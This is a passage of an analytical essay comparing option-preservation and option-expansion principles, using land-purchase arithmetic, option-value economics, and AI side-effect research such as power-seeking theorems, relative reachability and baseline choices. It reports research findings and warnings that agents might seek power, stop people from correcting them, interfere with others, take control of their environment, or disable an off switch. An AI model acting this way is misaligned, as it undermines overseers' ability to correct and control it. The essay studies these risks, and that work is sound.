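for any premium up to 16. Buying today yields $8-p$. With a premium of 4, waiting is worth 6 and buying is worth 4. With a premium of 10, buying today loses 2 on average, while waiting is still worth 3. As long as there is any premium at all, waiting is better, because half the time the owner avoids paying it for land that turns out to be worthless undeveloped.

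Quasi-option value supports an asymmetry between losing and declining to acquire. An owner who fells an old orchard cannot have it back next year, but someone who declines to buy a plot can normally buy it or a similar one later, once there is a reason to want it. Buying, however, may itself be irreversible. Traeger points out that the same equations apply to destroying an ecosystem and to sinking money into a project, and in both cases postponement can be the better choice. A person who treats quasi-option value as a reason for caution will therefore often be slow to acquire things, which is roughly how most people imagine the preservation principle working.

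But what this argument protects is the ability to choose later, and the asymmetry disappears when declining is final. If the offer lapses, waiting is worth 0 and the owner should buy at any premium below 8. More generally, suppose there is a probability $q$ that the land will still be available next period. Buying today is then better whenever

$$8-p\;>\;q\left(8-\tfrac{p}{2}\right).$$

At a premium of 4, the owner should buy today if the chance that the land stays on the market is below two thirds. At a premium of 1, the threshold rises to 14 in 15. A cheap acquisition is therefore worth making today even if the risk of losing the opportunity seems small, and many things can remove the opportunity, including rivals.

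In the landowner's original choice between WAIT, DISCARD, SWAP and ADD, the offer of the neighbouring plot lapses if the owner does not take it. The reply therefore doesn't apply to this choice, which is the case that separates the preservation principle from the expansion principle. Anyone who keeps the orchard only because of what they might later learn has the same kind of reason to take ADD, if the price is low enough. This reason fails the first test of stability because it also supports going beyond the baseline.

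The reply also weakens in a more gradual way. The forum essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that reversibility is a matter of degree, and so is the option value that delay retains. Delay often reduces the total benefit a little at a time and sometimes loses the opportunity altogether. It adds that delaying can be better than acting now only if one expects to decide with better information later or to find the action more worthwhile by then.

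Sometimes waiting brings no information. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers cases where the decision-maker can learn only by making an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms. The irreversibility effect can then vanish, so ignorance is not always a reason for restraint. In the arithmetic above, an owner who learns nothing by waiting again compares 20 with 25, and should develop.

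### Options to sell and options to buy

Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, model both sides of the problem together. A firm buys equipment now at price $b$. Later, when it knows more about demand, it can sell equipment at price $b_L$ or buy more at price $b_H$. Equipment is more *reversible* the less the firm loses by selling it, and more *expandable* the less extra the firm pays to buy more later.

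In the language of finance, the possibility of selling later is a *put option* and the possibility of buying later is a *call option*. A firm that buys a unit today acquires the put on that unit, because it can now sell it. It gives up the call, because it can no longer wait and buy the same unit later. The firm's incentive to buy one more unit is

$$q=N+\gamma P'-\gamma C'.$$

$N$ is what the unit would be worth on average if the firm could never adjust its holdings again, $P'$ is the value of the put, $C'$ is the value of the call, and $\gamma$ discounts the second period. The firm should keep buying as long as $q$ exceeds the price $b$.

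The second piece of land fits this formula, with $\gamma=1$. Kept for good, the land is worth 18 on average. Being able to develop it works like a resale price of 20, which the owner would use half the time in place of land worth nothing, so the put is worth 10. If the land stays on sale, the call is worth $8-p/2$, the value of waiting. The incentive to buy today is therefore

$$18+10-\left(8-\tfrac{p}{2}\right)=20+\tfrac{p}{2},$$

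which is less than the price of $20+p$, and the owner should wait. If the offer lapses there is no call to give up, so the incentive is 28 and the owner should buy at any premium below 8.

According to Abel and colleagues, economists had attributed too much of the case for waiting to irreversibility. Irreversibility removes the put, but the reason to wait is the call, which exists only if the firm can still buy later. A firm that can neither sell nor buy later has nothing to gain by waiting, and the ordinary calculation using $N$ is correct. If it can sell later but not buy, it should invest *more* than the ordinary calculation recommends. Their examples of limits on later purchases are scarce land, natural resource reserves, licences in short supply and the prospect that rivals will enter.

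Greater uncertainty makes the put more valuable, which favours buying, but it also makes the call more valuable, which favours waiting. Abel and colleagues conclude that the net effect is ambiguous. Not knowing what will matter can therefore be a reason to hold back or to stock up, depending on the prices at which one can sell and buy later.

They also find that some news makes no difference to the decision. Suppose the land were contaminated in bad times and worth −50 instead of 0. Its average value if kept permanently would fall from 18 to −7, but the put would rise from 10 to 35, so together they would still be worth 28. The owner would develop the land in bad times anyway, so it doesn't matter how bad they are. Being able to dispose of things cheaply therefore makes acquiring them look safer. The example assumes that contaminated land is still worth 20 to a developer, and without that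 assumption the purchase would be very poor.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Climate policy is the best-known case in which either choice seems to lose options. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, sets out two conflicting reasons for restraint. Greenhouse gases accumulate and may do permanent damage, so one may wish to emit less until one knows more. But equipment for controlling pollution is a sunk investment, since a power company that has fitted expensive equipment to its chimneys cannot get the money back by removing it. One may therefore also wish to build less of it until one knows more, in case it turns out to be wasted.

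Some economists had argued that if people expect to learn more about the damage from global warming, they should cut emissions more today. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that this does not follow from the standard theory. In 1980, Larry Epstein had published general conditions sufficient to determine how the prospect of learning affects present choices, but even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet them. Ulph and Ulph then derived a sufficient condition of their own and adapted an existing numerical model of warming. For most parameter values, the prospect of learning about damages meant that present cuts should be smaller. Presumably this is because people who will know more later can make larger cuts then if they need to, so they have less need to insure themselves now.

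*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later discussion paper from Resources for the Future, reports that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, and that Epstein's theorem applies to more problems than earlier work had suggested. The effect holds, for instance, if the value of information increases with flexibility, but it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another. One therefore has to check whether it holds in each case.

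These results make it harder to base the preservation principle on quasi-option value. With inaction as the baseline, the principle would count against a power company buying a filter, because the purchase closes off other uses for the money. Quasi-option value depends instead on how much each lost option would be worth after the news arrives, so a large loss can outweigh a small one, whichever of the two inaction would have caused.

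### What larger menus cost

The claim that a larger menu is never worse applies to a free chooser, who can ignore an item without losing anything, but real people often can't. Someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve cake, and a family may be in more danger if it is known to be able to pay a ransom. Options also take up time, attention and storage. However, long menus were not the main cause of indecision in the deferral experiment with lotteries, which is a reason not to make too much of these drawbacks.

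Costs like these limit how many uses are worth acquiring, but the limit depends on the upkeep and generally differs from the baseline number the owner started with. Suppose all uses are equally promising and the $k$-th use adds $1/(k(k+1))$ to the expected value of the best one. If keeping each use open costs 0.06, the owner should keep a third use, which adds 0.083, and decline a fourth, which adds 0.05. If it costs 0.1, the owner should give up the third use as well. If it costs 0.04, the fourth is worth having.

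Acquisition costs give a better reason than upkeep for keeping options without adding new ones. In the model of Abel and colleagues, the firm can usually sell equipment only for less than it would pay to buy it. If the resale price is 4 and the purchase price is 10, a unit that would bring in 7 is worth keeping but not worth buying. Whenever a unit would bring in between 4 and 10, the firm's best policy is neither to buy nor to sell. So an agent with no attachment to any baseline can behave much like someone who follows the preservation principle, because getting things costs more than keeping them.

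The two principles probably look alike in ordinary life because most people find new options hard to acquire and existing ones easy to keep. They therefore rarely notice that their reason for keeping options would also favour acquiring them. But the range of inaction, in which an agent keeps its options without acquiring more, is only as wide as the gap between how hard options are to acquire and how hard they are to keep. For an agent that can easily acquire land, money or influence, the gap is narrower, so the two principles look less alike.

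### Improving the ability to choose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom moves from keeping options to adding them in a single sentence of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He reasons that we may be deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, and that if so, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and to steer the future accordingly. He then recommends ensuring that a future humanity will have great powers and tend to use them wisely.

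The words "ideally improving" follow naturally from the reason Bostrom gives. Preservation is valuable here because people may later recognise what is worth having, so anything that makes them better at recognising it or acting on it is valuable for the same reason. Suppose that in the first land example no news will arrive unless the owner pays for a survey. The owner should develop the land and take 25 without the survey, but can preserve it and expect 28 with the survey, so the survey is worth up to 3. This calculation doesn't use a baseline, and a similar one for the power to steer wouldn't either.

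Bostrom's condition about wisdom does matter, though, and the arithmetic gives some idea of how much. The figure of 28 assumes that the owner always responds correctly to the news. An owner who always got it wrong would develop the land when it was worth 36 and keep it when it was worth nothing, for an average of 10. With a probability $h$ of responding correctly, preserving the land is worth

$$28h+10(1-h)=10+18h.$$

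This exceeds the 25 from developing now only if $h$ is above 5/6. Below 5/9 it is less than 20, and the owner would be better off with land that could only be developed. For a chooser this unreliable, even an extra option that costs nothing can do harm. Someone persuaded by Bostrom's reason might therefore want better judgement before more power. But better judgement is itself something to acquire, and having it strengthens the case for acquiring more power.

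## Deriving option preservation from uncertainty about goals

In the land example, waiting helped because the owner learned something before choosing. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an artificial assistant in a similar position, which starts work before it knows what its user wants. Researchers had proposed several penalties for side effects without agreeing on what problem the penalties were meant to solve. Turner and colleagues started from the assistant's uncertainty and worked out how it should behave.

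### An assistant that learns its goal late

Their model is an *assistance game*. A human and an assistant both aim to achieve the human's goal, but only the human knows what it is. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over possible goals, each of which assigns a reward to every state. At a random time that the assistant can't influence, the human tells it the whole goal. Until then, the assistant can learn nothing about the goal. Turner and colleagues compare this to an Uber driver with no passenger, who might drive to a spot from which they can quickly reach many likely customers.

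Once the assistant knows the goal, it should pursue it as well as it can, so the only open question is what to do beforehand. Suppose the message arrives at step $t$ and the goal turns out to be $R$. The total reward is then

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i R(s_i)+\gamma^t V^*_R(s_t).$$

The first part is the reward the assistant collects before it learns $R$. The second is the attainable value for $R$ from the state the assistant is in when it learns $R$.

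Now average over the possible goals. The assistant cannot adapt to $R$ before hearing it, so in the first part only the average reward of each state, $\bar R$, matters. The second part becomes attainable value averaged over goals, which is nearly the definition of power. Rearranging that definition gives

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)\big]=\bar R(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{Power}(s).$$

Substituting this and multiplying everything by $1-\gamma$ gives their Theorem 2.7. The assistant's expected return is

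$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\bar R(s_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{Power}(s_t)\big].$$

So the best policy trades off average reward before the message against power when it arrives. If every state has the same average reward, the assistant's actions don't affect the reward before the message, so it should maximize discounted power. If the message is likely never to arrive, only average reward matters. Quasi-option value likewise disappears when nobody expects to learn anything.

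For example, suppose an assistant chooses among WAIT, DISCARD, SWAP and ADD for the landowner, who will announce the next day how much each use is worth. The assistant's guesses about the five uses are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. All uses then look equally good in advance, so the assistant picks an action that leaves the most power, either SWAP or ADD. It buys land and doesn't care whether it keeps the orchard. The derivation was meant to explain why agents should avoid side effects, but here it leads to the expansion principle.

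### How much reward power is worth

Theorem 2.9 covers the case where the message has the same probability $p$ of arriving at every step. Having waited a long time then tells the assistant nothing about how much longer it will have to wait, so it can use one fixed policy throughout. That policy is optimal for the reward

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)\big],$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. With probability $1-p$ no message comes, and the assistant gets the average reward. With probability $p$ the message comes, and the state is worth whatever the assistant can now achieve from it. The discount is heavier because the period of ignorance may end at any step. This turns a problem that is generally very hard to compute into an ordinary one.

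The theorem also determines how much reward an assistant should give up for more power. Suppose the site can stay undeveloped until the owner speaks, and $\gamma=0.99$. Having four uses open instead of three raises power by 0.05, and so raises average attainable value by $99\times0.05=4.95$. An assistant that expects to wait about 100 steps ($p=0.01$) should give up to 0.05 of average reward per step to have the fourth use open. One that expects to wait about ten steps ($p=0.1$) should give up to 0.55 per step, which is more than the average use is worth.

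Turner and colleagues warn directly after Theorem 2.7 that it may be a bad idea for an agent to maximize its own power in some environments. An agent that shares an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it so that it can better pursue its present objective. It may also wander so far that they can no longer easily reach it.

Neither problem can arise inside the model. The message always gets through, and the human's only actions are messages, which change nothing else in the world. The assistant has nobody to take power from, and whatever power it gathers will later serve the human's true goal. Under those assumptions, a sensible human would want it to gather power. The warning is about giving the resulting objective to an agent for which the assumptions are false.

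### A baseline that changes nothing

Penalties for side effects usually compare the agent's position with what inaction would have left. Turner and colleagues show in Proposition 3.3 that one can write the assistant's objective in this form too:

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\big]-V^*_R(s_i)\Big].$$

Here $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state the assistant would have been in at step $i$ had it done nothing from the start. The bracket looks like a penalty for falling below the inaction baseline, and $p/(1-p)$ looks like its weight, which grows as the assistant expects to learn the goal sooner.

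To prove the proposition, Turner and colleagues start from the reward in Theorem 2.9, subtract the value of the inaction state, and then divide by $1-p$. That value depends on the step number and not on anything the assistant does, so subtracting it lowers every policy's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The proposition also holds if any other fixed policy replaces inaction, so a baseline in which the assistant burned down the orchard would lead to the same behaviour.

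The site shows this in numbers. The last column instead counts only the shortfall against WAIT for each possible goal, then averages over goals.

| Action | Power | Power relative to WAIT | Power relative to DISCARD | Average loss against WAIT, goal by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 0.75 | 0 | +0.08 | 0 |
| DISCARD | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| SWAP | 0.80 | +0.05 | +0.13 | 0.03 |
| ADD | 0.80 | +0.05 | +0.13 | 0 |

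The first three columns of figures rank the actions identically. Only the last column separates SWAP from ADD and puts WAIT level with ADD. SWAP hurts the owner only if the orchard is the best of all five uses. This has a probability of 1/5, and the average gap between the best and second-best uses is then 1/6, so the average loss is 1/30. SWAP also brings an average gain of 1/12 from the clinic and the workshop. Subtracting the loss from this gain gives the 0.05 in the other columns.

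A baseline affects behaviour only if the rule treats gains and losses differently. Uncertainty about goals doesn't create this difference, because an assistant that maximizes expected reward gives a missed gain the same weight as an equal loss.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to their game, and that choosing the baseline and deciding how to treat gains is still "more of an art than a science".

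Their experiments could not settle the matter either. They used two small grid worlds, one with a crate that the agent can push irretrievably into a corner and one with a pacing human it can bump into. They scored each agent by its reward over ten steps plus what it could then achieve for a newly revealed goal. An agent with the two-way penalty from *Conservative Agency* beat an agent without any penalty on 78% of 1,000 random goals in the crate world but only 49% in the human world, and they were unsure why the results differed. They also tried a version without the absolute value, which penalized gains in attainable value and rewarded losses. It produced the same behaviour as the two-way penalty, so these worlds were too simple to show whether the treatment of gains matters.

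### Where the asymmetry comes from

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, had begun from a similar idea. People mind side effects, they suggest, because they may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. So they give the agent an extra reward in each state $s$, proportional to

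$$\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s).$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach one particular state, $F(i)$ is the task's probability, and $V_i^*(s)$ is the discounted reachability of that state from $s$. Krakovna and colleagues make all tasks equally likely, so the sum is average reachability and the extra reward implements the expansion principle. Turner and colleagues note that this is approximately the special case of Theorem 2.9 in which each possible goal is to be in one particular state.

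Krakovna and colleagues saw that this basic version encourages interference, and they modified it. They imagine a second agent, the reference agent, which follows the baseline policy until the future task begins. Both agents then head for the new goal. Whichever gets there first has to wait, and the real agent collects its reward only when both have arrived. Without chance, the value of task $i$ becomes

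$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}=\min\big(V_i^*(s),\,V_i^*(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the reference agent's state and $N_i$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to complete the task. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent five steps from a school could claim 0.951 under the basic version. If the reference agent is ten steps away, the modified version pays only 0.904. An agent that has drifted to fifteen steps away gets 0.860, so falling behind the baseline still costs it something.

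This gives the same incentives as relative reachability, because

$$\max\big(V_i^*(s')-V_i^*(s),\,0\big)=V_i^*(s')-\min\big(V_i^*(s),\,V_i^*(s')\big).$$

The agent again cannot affect the first term on the right, so maximizing the minimum is the same as minimizing the loss. At the site, without discounting, the basic reward is highest for SWAP and ADD. The modified reward is 0.6 for WAIT and ADD, and 0.4 for DISCARD and SWAP.

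Krakovna and colleagues describe their approach as deriving a reward for options from simple assumptions and a formal definition of interference. That is accurate, but uncertainty about the next task yields only the basic version of the reward. The minimum comes from a second assumption, which they state openly, that the agent should depart from the default course of action only to complete its current task.

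That premise does not follow from uncertainty about the goal, and can conflict with it. Suppose the next task is equally likely to require any of the five uses. The agent can carry it out with probability 0.6 after WAIT and 0.8 after SWAP. Someone who only wanted the next task done would choose SWAP. The modified reward favours WAIT because it gives no credit for being able to build a clinic if inaction would have made that impossible, however likely the owner is to ask for one.

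Krakovna and colleagues justify the filter by appealing to responsibility: if doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent did not cause it, so it is not a side effect of the agent's actions. This may well be a good reason to treat losses and missed gains differently, but it is a claim about what agents are responsible for, which cannot follow from a probability distribution over tasks. The preservation principle therefore needs a reason of this kind to pass the first test of stability, which requires that the principle's justification not extend beyond the baseline.

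### What the power theorems prove

The assistant in the delayed-specification game seeks power because it is unsure of its own goal. The better-known theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* are about agents that know their goals, and only someone trying to predict what those agents will do might be unsure of them.

Turner and colleagues define "most goals" precisely there. They consider every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among states. A claim holds for most goals if, for every reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions support it as oppose it. For example, a goal that values only the orchard can be shuffled so that the reward falls on any of the five uses. SWAP then does better than WAIT in two cases (the clinic and the workshop), worse in one (the orchard), and equally well in the other two (housing and the school).

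The proof pairs each goal that favours WAIT over SWAP with its own partner that favours SWAP. If a goal favours WAIT, the orchard must be worth more than any of the other four uses. Exchanging the values of the orchard and the clinic gives the partner goal, which favours SWAP. At least as many goals therefore favour SWAP as favour WAIT. The pairing works because the uses open after SWAP contain a relabelled copy of those open after WAIT.

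Turner and colleagues prove two main kinds of result this way. In the first, an action whose possible futures include a copy of another action's futures tends to leave the agent with more power. It also tends to be optimal, under a further condition on how else those futures can be reached. This holds at any discount rate, but it requires an exact symmetry that real environments rarely have. The second kind applies more widely and concerns agents that maximize average reward over the long run. These agents tend to end up in larger sets of long-run outcomes and tend not to settle permanently in any given state. In Pac-Man, "game over" is a single final state and staying alive leads to thousands of others, so avoiding the ghosts serves most goals, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

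More power does not always make an action optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example with three final states. One route leads to a position with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach all three, and the other to a position with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two. When rewards are independent and evenly spread, the second route is the better choice with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for most goals and an agent that already knows its goal does not benefit from keeping the other states reachable.

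Turner and colleagues list other limits. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but trained systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their environment. Counting shuffled goals equally also ignores that designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues say outright that the results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

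### Objections and a partial vindication

Thorstad develops the point about counting by arguing that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. For example, there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, so most shufflings of a helper's values would favour some crime, but this hardly shows that the helper came close to committing one. In an earlier and longer version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also argues that the theorems are compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because it thinks shutdown is best.

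Thorstad's other main example, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, filled with harmless activities such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. Either designers can easily make agents safe by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same. In the second case, the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, including behaviour around shutdown. The apple, pear and cherry orchards raise the same problem, because dividing one option into three increased the number of options without changing the land.

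These objections seem strong against using the theorems to predict what an arbitrary AI system will do, but they are much weaker against the delayed-specification result. There, the assistant itself considers the alternative goals possible and weights each by how likely it thinks that goal is. It would not favor Dreamland unless it thought its user might care which sheep it counted. So an agent that follows the expansion principle because it is unsure what matters is not making the mistake Thorstad describes.

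In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what instrumental rationality implies for agents whose desires are picked at random, and finds some general tendencies, including leaving less to chance and preserving their desires. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but denies that this amounts to a tendency to make options as likely as possible to remain. Disempowering humanity might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow's distinction is close to the one between the two principles. However, Gallow describes a bias in agents that mainly want other things, and an agent whose objective included average attainable value would have more than a bias.

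Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both critics and in effect partly vindicates the claim they dispute. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery another does, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals will probably choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

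Most real choices close off some things and open others, so neither condition will often hold. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict agents' choices when we know nothing about their goals. Which of two positions gives an agent more power can depend on how many outcomes would satisfy it. Suppose there are five outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other four equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that would be content with any of four outcomes does better in the first position, where it is certain to get one of them, than in the second, where its chance is 6/7. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is 3/7 instead of 1/4.

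Tarsney thinks this matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is attractive to an agent with almost any goals. The theory predicts much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life.

This incompleteness also matters for people with incomplete values, who may have no probability distribution over goals with which to average. SWAP is better than WAIT only if the orchard and the clinic are interchangeable as far as anyone knows. Someone who refuses to treat them as interchangeable can decline SWAP without being inconsistent. But incomplete values are no reason to decline ADD when gaining the new option requires giving nothing up.

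### Whether a loss-only penalty inherits the tendency

If keeping options open tends to give an agent power, a penalty for losing options might encourage power-seeking. Adam Shimi raised this worry in a comment on Krakovna's AXRP interview, while reading the paper on optimal policies. Shimi suggested that policies that seek power also seem to maintain relative reachability, so the measure might allow power-seeking, which would be a rather large side effect. Even with an inaction baseline, whichever of two actions reduces the agent's options less leaves it with more power and incurs the smaller penalty.

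Turner replied that relative reachability penalizes only losses of reachability relative to a baseline. If the agent could reach a thousand states by following the baseline, it is penalized for losing access to those states or similar ones. This penalty does not make the agent maximize its options, and some variants would even penalize it for gaining more options than the baseline offers. Shimi accepted this answer.

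Shimi and Turner both have a point, and the site example shows where each applies. Below the baseline, avoiding loss also keeps power, so WAIT beats DISCARD on both counts. Above the baseline, the two can differ. ADD leaves more power than WAIT but earns no credit for it, and SWAP leaves more power than WAIT but still incurs a penalty. Turner's reply holds only because the penalty ignores gains. If the baseline merely subtracted a constant, as in Proposition 3.3, Shimi's suspicion would have been correct.

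The reply also covers only how the penalty scores new options, but an agent could seek power for other reasons. Krakovna added, through the interview's host, that an agent with an incentive to interfere might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options. Such an agent would want power to protect options already in the baseline.

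## The choice of baseline

A loss-only penalty gives no credit for gains, but the baseline determines what counts as a gain or a loss. Researchers have mostly used three baselines. The *starting-state baseline* is the situation in which the agent began work. The *inaction baseline* is what would have been reachable if the agent had done nothing from the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have been reachable if it had skipped only its latest action. Each baseline leads to unwanted behaviour in at least one simple case.

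### Measuring from the starting state

The starting state is the easiest baseline to use because it requires no estimate of what would otherwise have happened. It works well when only the agent causes changes. But in most places options also disappear because other people use things up, and a penalty measured from the starting state counts those losses too, which gives the agent a reason to interfere. If we ignore discounting and luck, using this morning's state as the baseline makes the two principles coincide at the landowner's site, so the owner has a reason to buy the neighbour's plot or obstruct anyone else who wants it.

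Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a simple simulated restaurant laid out on a grid. After each of the agent's moves, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt on the way makes the trip neither faster nor slower. Agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They used a scale on which 1 means the agent behaved as they wanted and 0 means it took the customer's food.

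An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because taking the sushi earned it nothing extra and it usually didn't. With a loss-only penalty measured from the starting state, the score fell to 0, while with either inaction baseline it was close to 1. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that did best on a measure hidden from the agent. The scores near 1 are therefore best cases, but a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the score of 0. Both routes earned the same reward, so presumably even a light penalty was enough to lead the agent to take the food.

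A two-state example in the later paper on future tasks shows how easily this incentive arises. An event will move the world permanently from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. Both states are reachable from state 0, but only state 1 is reachable from state 1. Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for being able to carry out a future task, which is to reach state $i$ with probability $F(i)$. The agent does better by preventing the event whenever

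$$F(0)>(1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, it will leave the event alone only if a task that needs state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as one that needs state 0.

The same incentive may lead such an agent to seek control of its environment to stop people from eliminating options, as Krakovna warned on AXRP. The customer will keep eating dishes, and controlling the restaurant is probably easier than taking each dish away. This baseline therefore fails the second test of stability, because an agent optimising for the rule gains by acquiring power over others.

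### Inaction from the start

The customer eats the sushi even if the agent does nothing, so the meal does not count as a loss under the inaction baseline. In the paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues use this idea to define an incentive to interfere. They remove the reward for the agent's task and keep only the reward for preserving options. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then does better than the baseline policy of doing nothing.

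They then proved that their modified reward, which is given only once the reference agent has also reached the goal, creates no such incentive in a deterministic environment. The reference agent's distance from the goal limits how large the reward can be. Doing nothing keeps the agent in the same state as the reference agent and earns the maximum reward, so no other policy can do better.

Their experiments agreed with the proof. In a version of the sushi task, agents that calculated the reward exactly interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. Agents that approximated the reward with a small neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it, averaged over 50 seeds. In two other tasks, the approximating agents caused as many side effects with the baseline as without it, 0.12 per episode when a vase was in the agent's path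 and 0.22 when there was a box to push aside. This is weak evidence that the baseline does no harm in other settings, because only the agent changes anything in those two tasks.

Random events make the baseline harder to choose. Suppose a person who walks into the room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person when an accident is going to happen, and should not break the vase itself when one isn't. If the baseline is an average over both outcomes, the intact vase has a reachability of 0.9. After an accident its actual reachability is 0, and the agent is penalized for the difference, so it has a reason to keep people out. Comparing averages on both sides removes that reason, because leaving the person alone gives 0.9 in each case, but it also lets an agent keep the person out and break the vase itself one time in ten without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues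 suggest comparing the actual state with what inaction would have led to given the same random events. In a simulation, one can do this by fixing the random seed, but they do not know how to do it anywhere else.

The inaction baseline can also reward an agent for undoing its own work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In another of the early grid tasks, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the rescue makes outcomes with a broken vase slightly harder to reach. If breaking it would take three steps, those outcomes have a reachability of $0.99^3=0.970$, and the agent is penalized for a shortfall of 0.03 on each of them for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent can keep its 50 points and end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

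In the table, the scores for loss-only reachability penalties run from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best available.

| Task | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the customer's food | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | Putting the rescued vase back | near 1 | 0 with discounting, near 1 without | near 1 |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner for good | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

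Without discounting, the state in which the vase is broken is still fully reachable after the rescue, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. Two-way penalties led to offsetting with or without discounting, because the rescue is itself a change. In the box task, an agent with no penalty scored 0, as did agents penalized for being unable to return to the start, whichever baseline they used. In a fourth task, some loss-only penalties measured against an inaction baseline let the agent disable its off switch.

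An objection from Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, seems to apply even to undiscounted losses measured from inaction, which these results support as a formal version of the preservation principle. The point of curing cancer is that people live longer and go on to do things. If the agent had done nothing, those people would have died without eating more sandwiches or felling more trees. Each option that a survivor uses up is therefore a loss compared with inaction, and the agent that cured them has a reason to restrain them. The proof about interference does not rule this out, because it covers only an agent with no task, which can go on doing nothing.

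The problem probably gets worse with time. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that reversing changes made long ago may do severe harm, because people will have made decisions that rely on those changes. Krakovna similarly objects that the longer an agent works, the less the real world resembles one in which it never acted, and the less relevant the comparison seems.

### Inaction one step at a time

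The stepwise baseline removes offsetting by counting each change only once, when the agent makes it. After the agent rescues the vase, inaction would leave it intact on the floor, so putting it back on the belt would be a new loss.

In its simplest form, this baseline misses effects that take time. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is intact just after the drop, and by the time it hits the ground its breaking is what would happen by default. To catch such effects, researchers use *inaction rollouts*, which are predictions of what would follow if the agent did nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues average the reachability of an outcome $o$ along the whole prediction:

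$$\bar R(s,o)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R(s_k,o),$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction from $s$. The penalty then compares the prediction after the agent's action with the prediction after inaction. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt where it will break two steps later, and reachability itself is undiscounted. The outcomes with an intact vase then lose $\gamma^2=0.98$ of their full value immediately, so the delay saves the agent almost nothing.

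Rollouts do not help when the agent's task requires it to start something that it should later stop. In an example from the paper on future tasks, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default. Closing the door then does not reduce a loss-only penalty, and may even increase a two-way penalty. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the baseline and the agent has a reason to close the door.

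Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives a more alarming version in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination while a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, running the light is the default outcome, so the agent has no further reason to brake.

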